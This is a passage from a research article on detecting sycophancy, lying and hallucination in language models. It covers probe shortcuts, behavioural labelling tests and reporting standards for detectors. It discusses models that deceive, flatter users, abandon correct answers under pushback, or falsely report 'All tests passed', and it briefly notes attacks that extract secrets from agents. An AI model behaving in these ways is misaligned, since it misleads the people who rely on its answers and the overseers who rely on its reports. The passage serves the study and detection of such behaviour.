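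When true and false answers appeared under the same persona prompt, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama-3.3-70B. A similar probe without the added questions had 0.885, although the new probe's training data also included one more topic, chemical symbols.

Pairing a truthful reply with a deceptive one removes only the clues that the two replies share. Cundy and Gleave's dataset puts both replies after the same prompt, so the prompt can't reveal the label. But a probe trained on the dataset's nearly 130,000 replies had an AUROC of only 0.032 in a test where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, such a probe would typically score "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)".

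The new probe scored perfectly on this test, as expected, because its training data separated truth from obedience. There are probably other giveaways that nobody has listed. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for specific giveaways but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the persona test. Adding variety without knowing which giveaway to target is even less reliable. Hopkins and colleagues found that a wider mix of lies did not improve transfer.

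### Labels that don't depend on wording

Choosing examples carefully helps little if the labels are poor. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) labels agreement by matching keywords. One of the judge prompts used by Bohacek and colleagues counts any reply that accepts the user's premise as sycophantic, whether or not the premise is true. A detector that reproduced either set of labels perfectly would detect agreement rather than sycophancy.

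A behavioural test compares the reply with what the model does under other conditions. For sycophancy, researchers can ask the question again without the user's opinion. In the earlier example, a user suggests that a bug is on line 12 and the model agrees. The table shows three invented models. The last column gives the chance that a researcher who asks once with the opinion and once without it sees the model switch to line 12 and labels the reply sycophantic.

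| | Picks line 12 unprompted | Picks line 12 after the suggestion | Effect of the suggestion | Labelled sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 70 points | 72% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | None | 25% |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | None | 9% |

The test works well for model A. At least seven eighths of the model's agreement is due to the suggestion, although the test can't show which individual replies would have been the same without it. Model B ignores the suggestion and picks at random between two lines, but the test mislabels a quarter of the model's replies.

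This happens with real models too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed conversations with and without one line of pushback from the user, keeping everything else the same. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any pushback.

Repeating the neutral question helps, but it takes many repetitions to show that a model answers consistently. Huang and Zhang calculate that after 21 identical answers, the chance of a different one could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the chance could be as high as 45% after five identical answers, the number that von Klinski and colleagues sampled. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds another check by keeping only questions that a model still answers correctly after the answer options are swapped.

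However, a detector trained after discarding every uncertain question would miss the cases in which models are most easily swayed. On moral questions, a user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model was close to undecided than when its answers had all agreed with one another.

A real change of answer may also be justified. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the user's message may contain valid evidence, such as an error message that mentions line 12, so the neutral version should keep the evidence and remove only the opinion. The rest of the context should stay the same, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found signs that adding any context, even text unrelated to the user, makes some models agree more.

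Pushback can also lead a model to check its work. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, a user's opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Sonnet usually redid the calculation when it changed its answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A label based only on whether the answer changed would not distinguish the two models' behaviour. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by also recording whether the original answer, the user's opinion and the final answer are correct.

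When a question has no correct answer, researchers can reverse the user's opinion and check whether the model's answer changes with it, as *SWAY* (2026) does. Praise is harder to label because it has no objective standard, as Vennemeyer and colleagues note. Researchers could present the same work as a stranger's and check whether the model praises it less.

For lies, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks the model three times, without pressure, what it believes and records "no belief" if the answers conflict. This check is less reliable for models that researchers have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* warns that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict.

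Researchers can label hallucinations by checking a claim against a source or against a fact they planted. *HaloGuard 1.0* used planted facts for a different purpose, to test whether attackers could make an AI agent reveal secrets. It hid passwords and similar values in the agent's environment and searched the agent's replies for exact matches, because an invented but plausible password might fool a judge.

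### Giving the detector what the reply leaves out

Suppose a model replies "Yes, the bug is on line 12" in 100 conversations, and would have picked line 12 anyway in 60 of them. A detector that reads only the reply can label at most 60 of these correctly, however good its training data is. If it also receives the model's answer to the neutral question, it only has to compare two line numbers.

This requires at least one extra answer per reply, and several if the model's answers vary. It is also difficult when the opinion is part of the request. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter has already decided to resign, and a version without that decision would be a different request.

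For other behaviours, the information a detector lacks may already exist. "All tests passed" could be true or false, but if the log contains no test run, the claim is false. Similarly, a summary is easier to check with the original document. HaloGuard's developers acknowledge that a safe request can become unsafe when combined with a retrieved document or a tool's output. HaloGuard receives only the user's request, so more training on requests alone can't fix this problem.

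A detector that is given a source document may still ignore it if the claim's wording predicts the label well enough. A developer can test this by keeping the claim unchanged and replacing its supporting document with one that contradicts it. The hallucination score should rise if the detector is using the document. Such swaps would also make good training pairs, because the claim's wording is the same in both. But if a language model writes all the contradicting documents, the detector could learn to recognize their style instead. The detector also depends on having a correct source available when it is used.

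### What to report before relying on a detector

Besides a score on held-out data, a developer should report the following:

- **The labels.** This includes who or what supplied them and how often people agreed on a random sample. The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed only cases in which their classifier disagreed with a benchmark, and attributed about half to wrong labels. Correcting these cut the smaller classifier's reported miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Such a review can only improve the score, because it never finds cases in which the classifier and the benchmark are both wrong.
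- **The behavioural test, if there was one.** The report should give the exact wording, the number of repeated answers and how often answers changed without pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that sycophancy benchmarks each fix their own pushback wording and number of turns. These choices matter. When Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far an opposing opinion moved them, and again by how far mere doubt did, the two rankings had almost no correlation.
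- **The input and a baseline.** Readers need to know exactly what the detector receives, and how well a word-count baseline and a strong text-based detector do with the same text and training examples.
- **Error rates on new sources.** The threshold should be fixed in advance, and the expected base rate should accompany the results so that readers can work out precision. Averages need a breakdown by language, topic and type of behaviour. The average false positive rate of HaloGuard's smaller classifier across languages, 23.9%, hides the much higher rates for Indic and Southeast Asian ones.
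- **Examples in which wording and behaviour disagree.** These should include innocent cases with suspicious wording and genuine cases with bland wording, preferably from a different writer or model than the training pairs.
- **The effect of each remedy.** A version trained without the remedy, on the same amount of data, shows whether it helped and whether it strengthened another shortcut.
- **Performance after training against the score.** If the score serves as a reward, this means recall before and after training, measured with independent labels.
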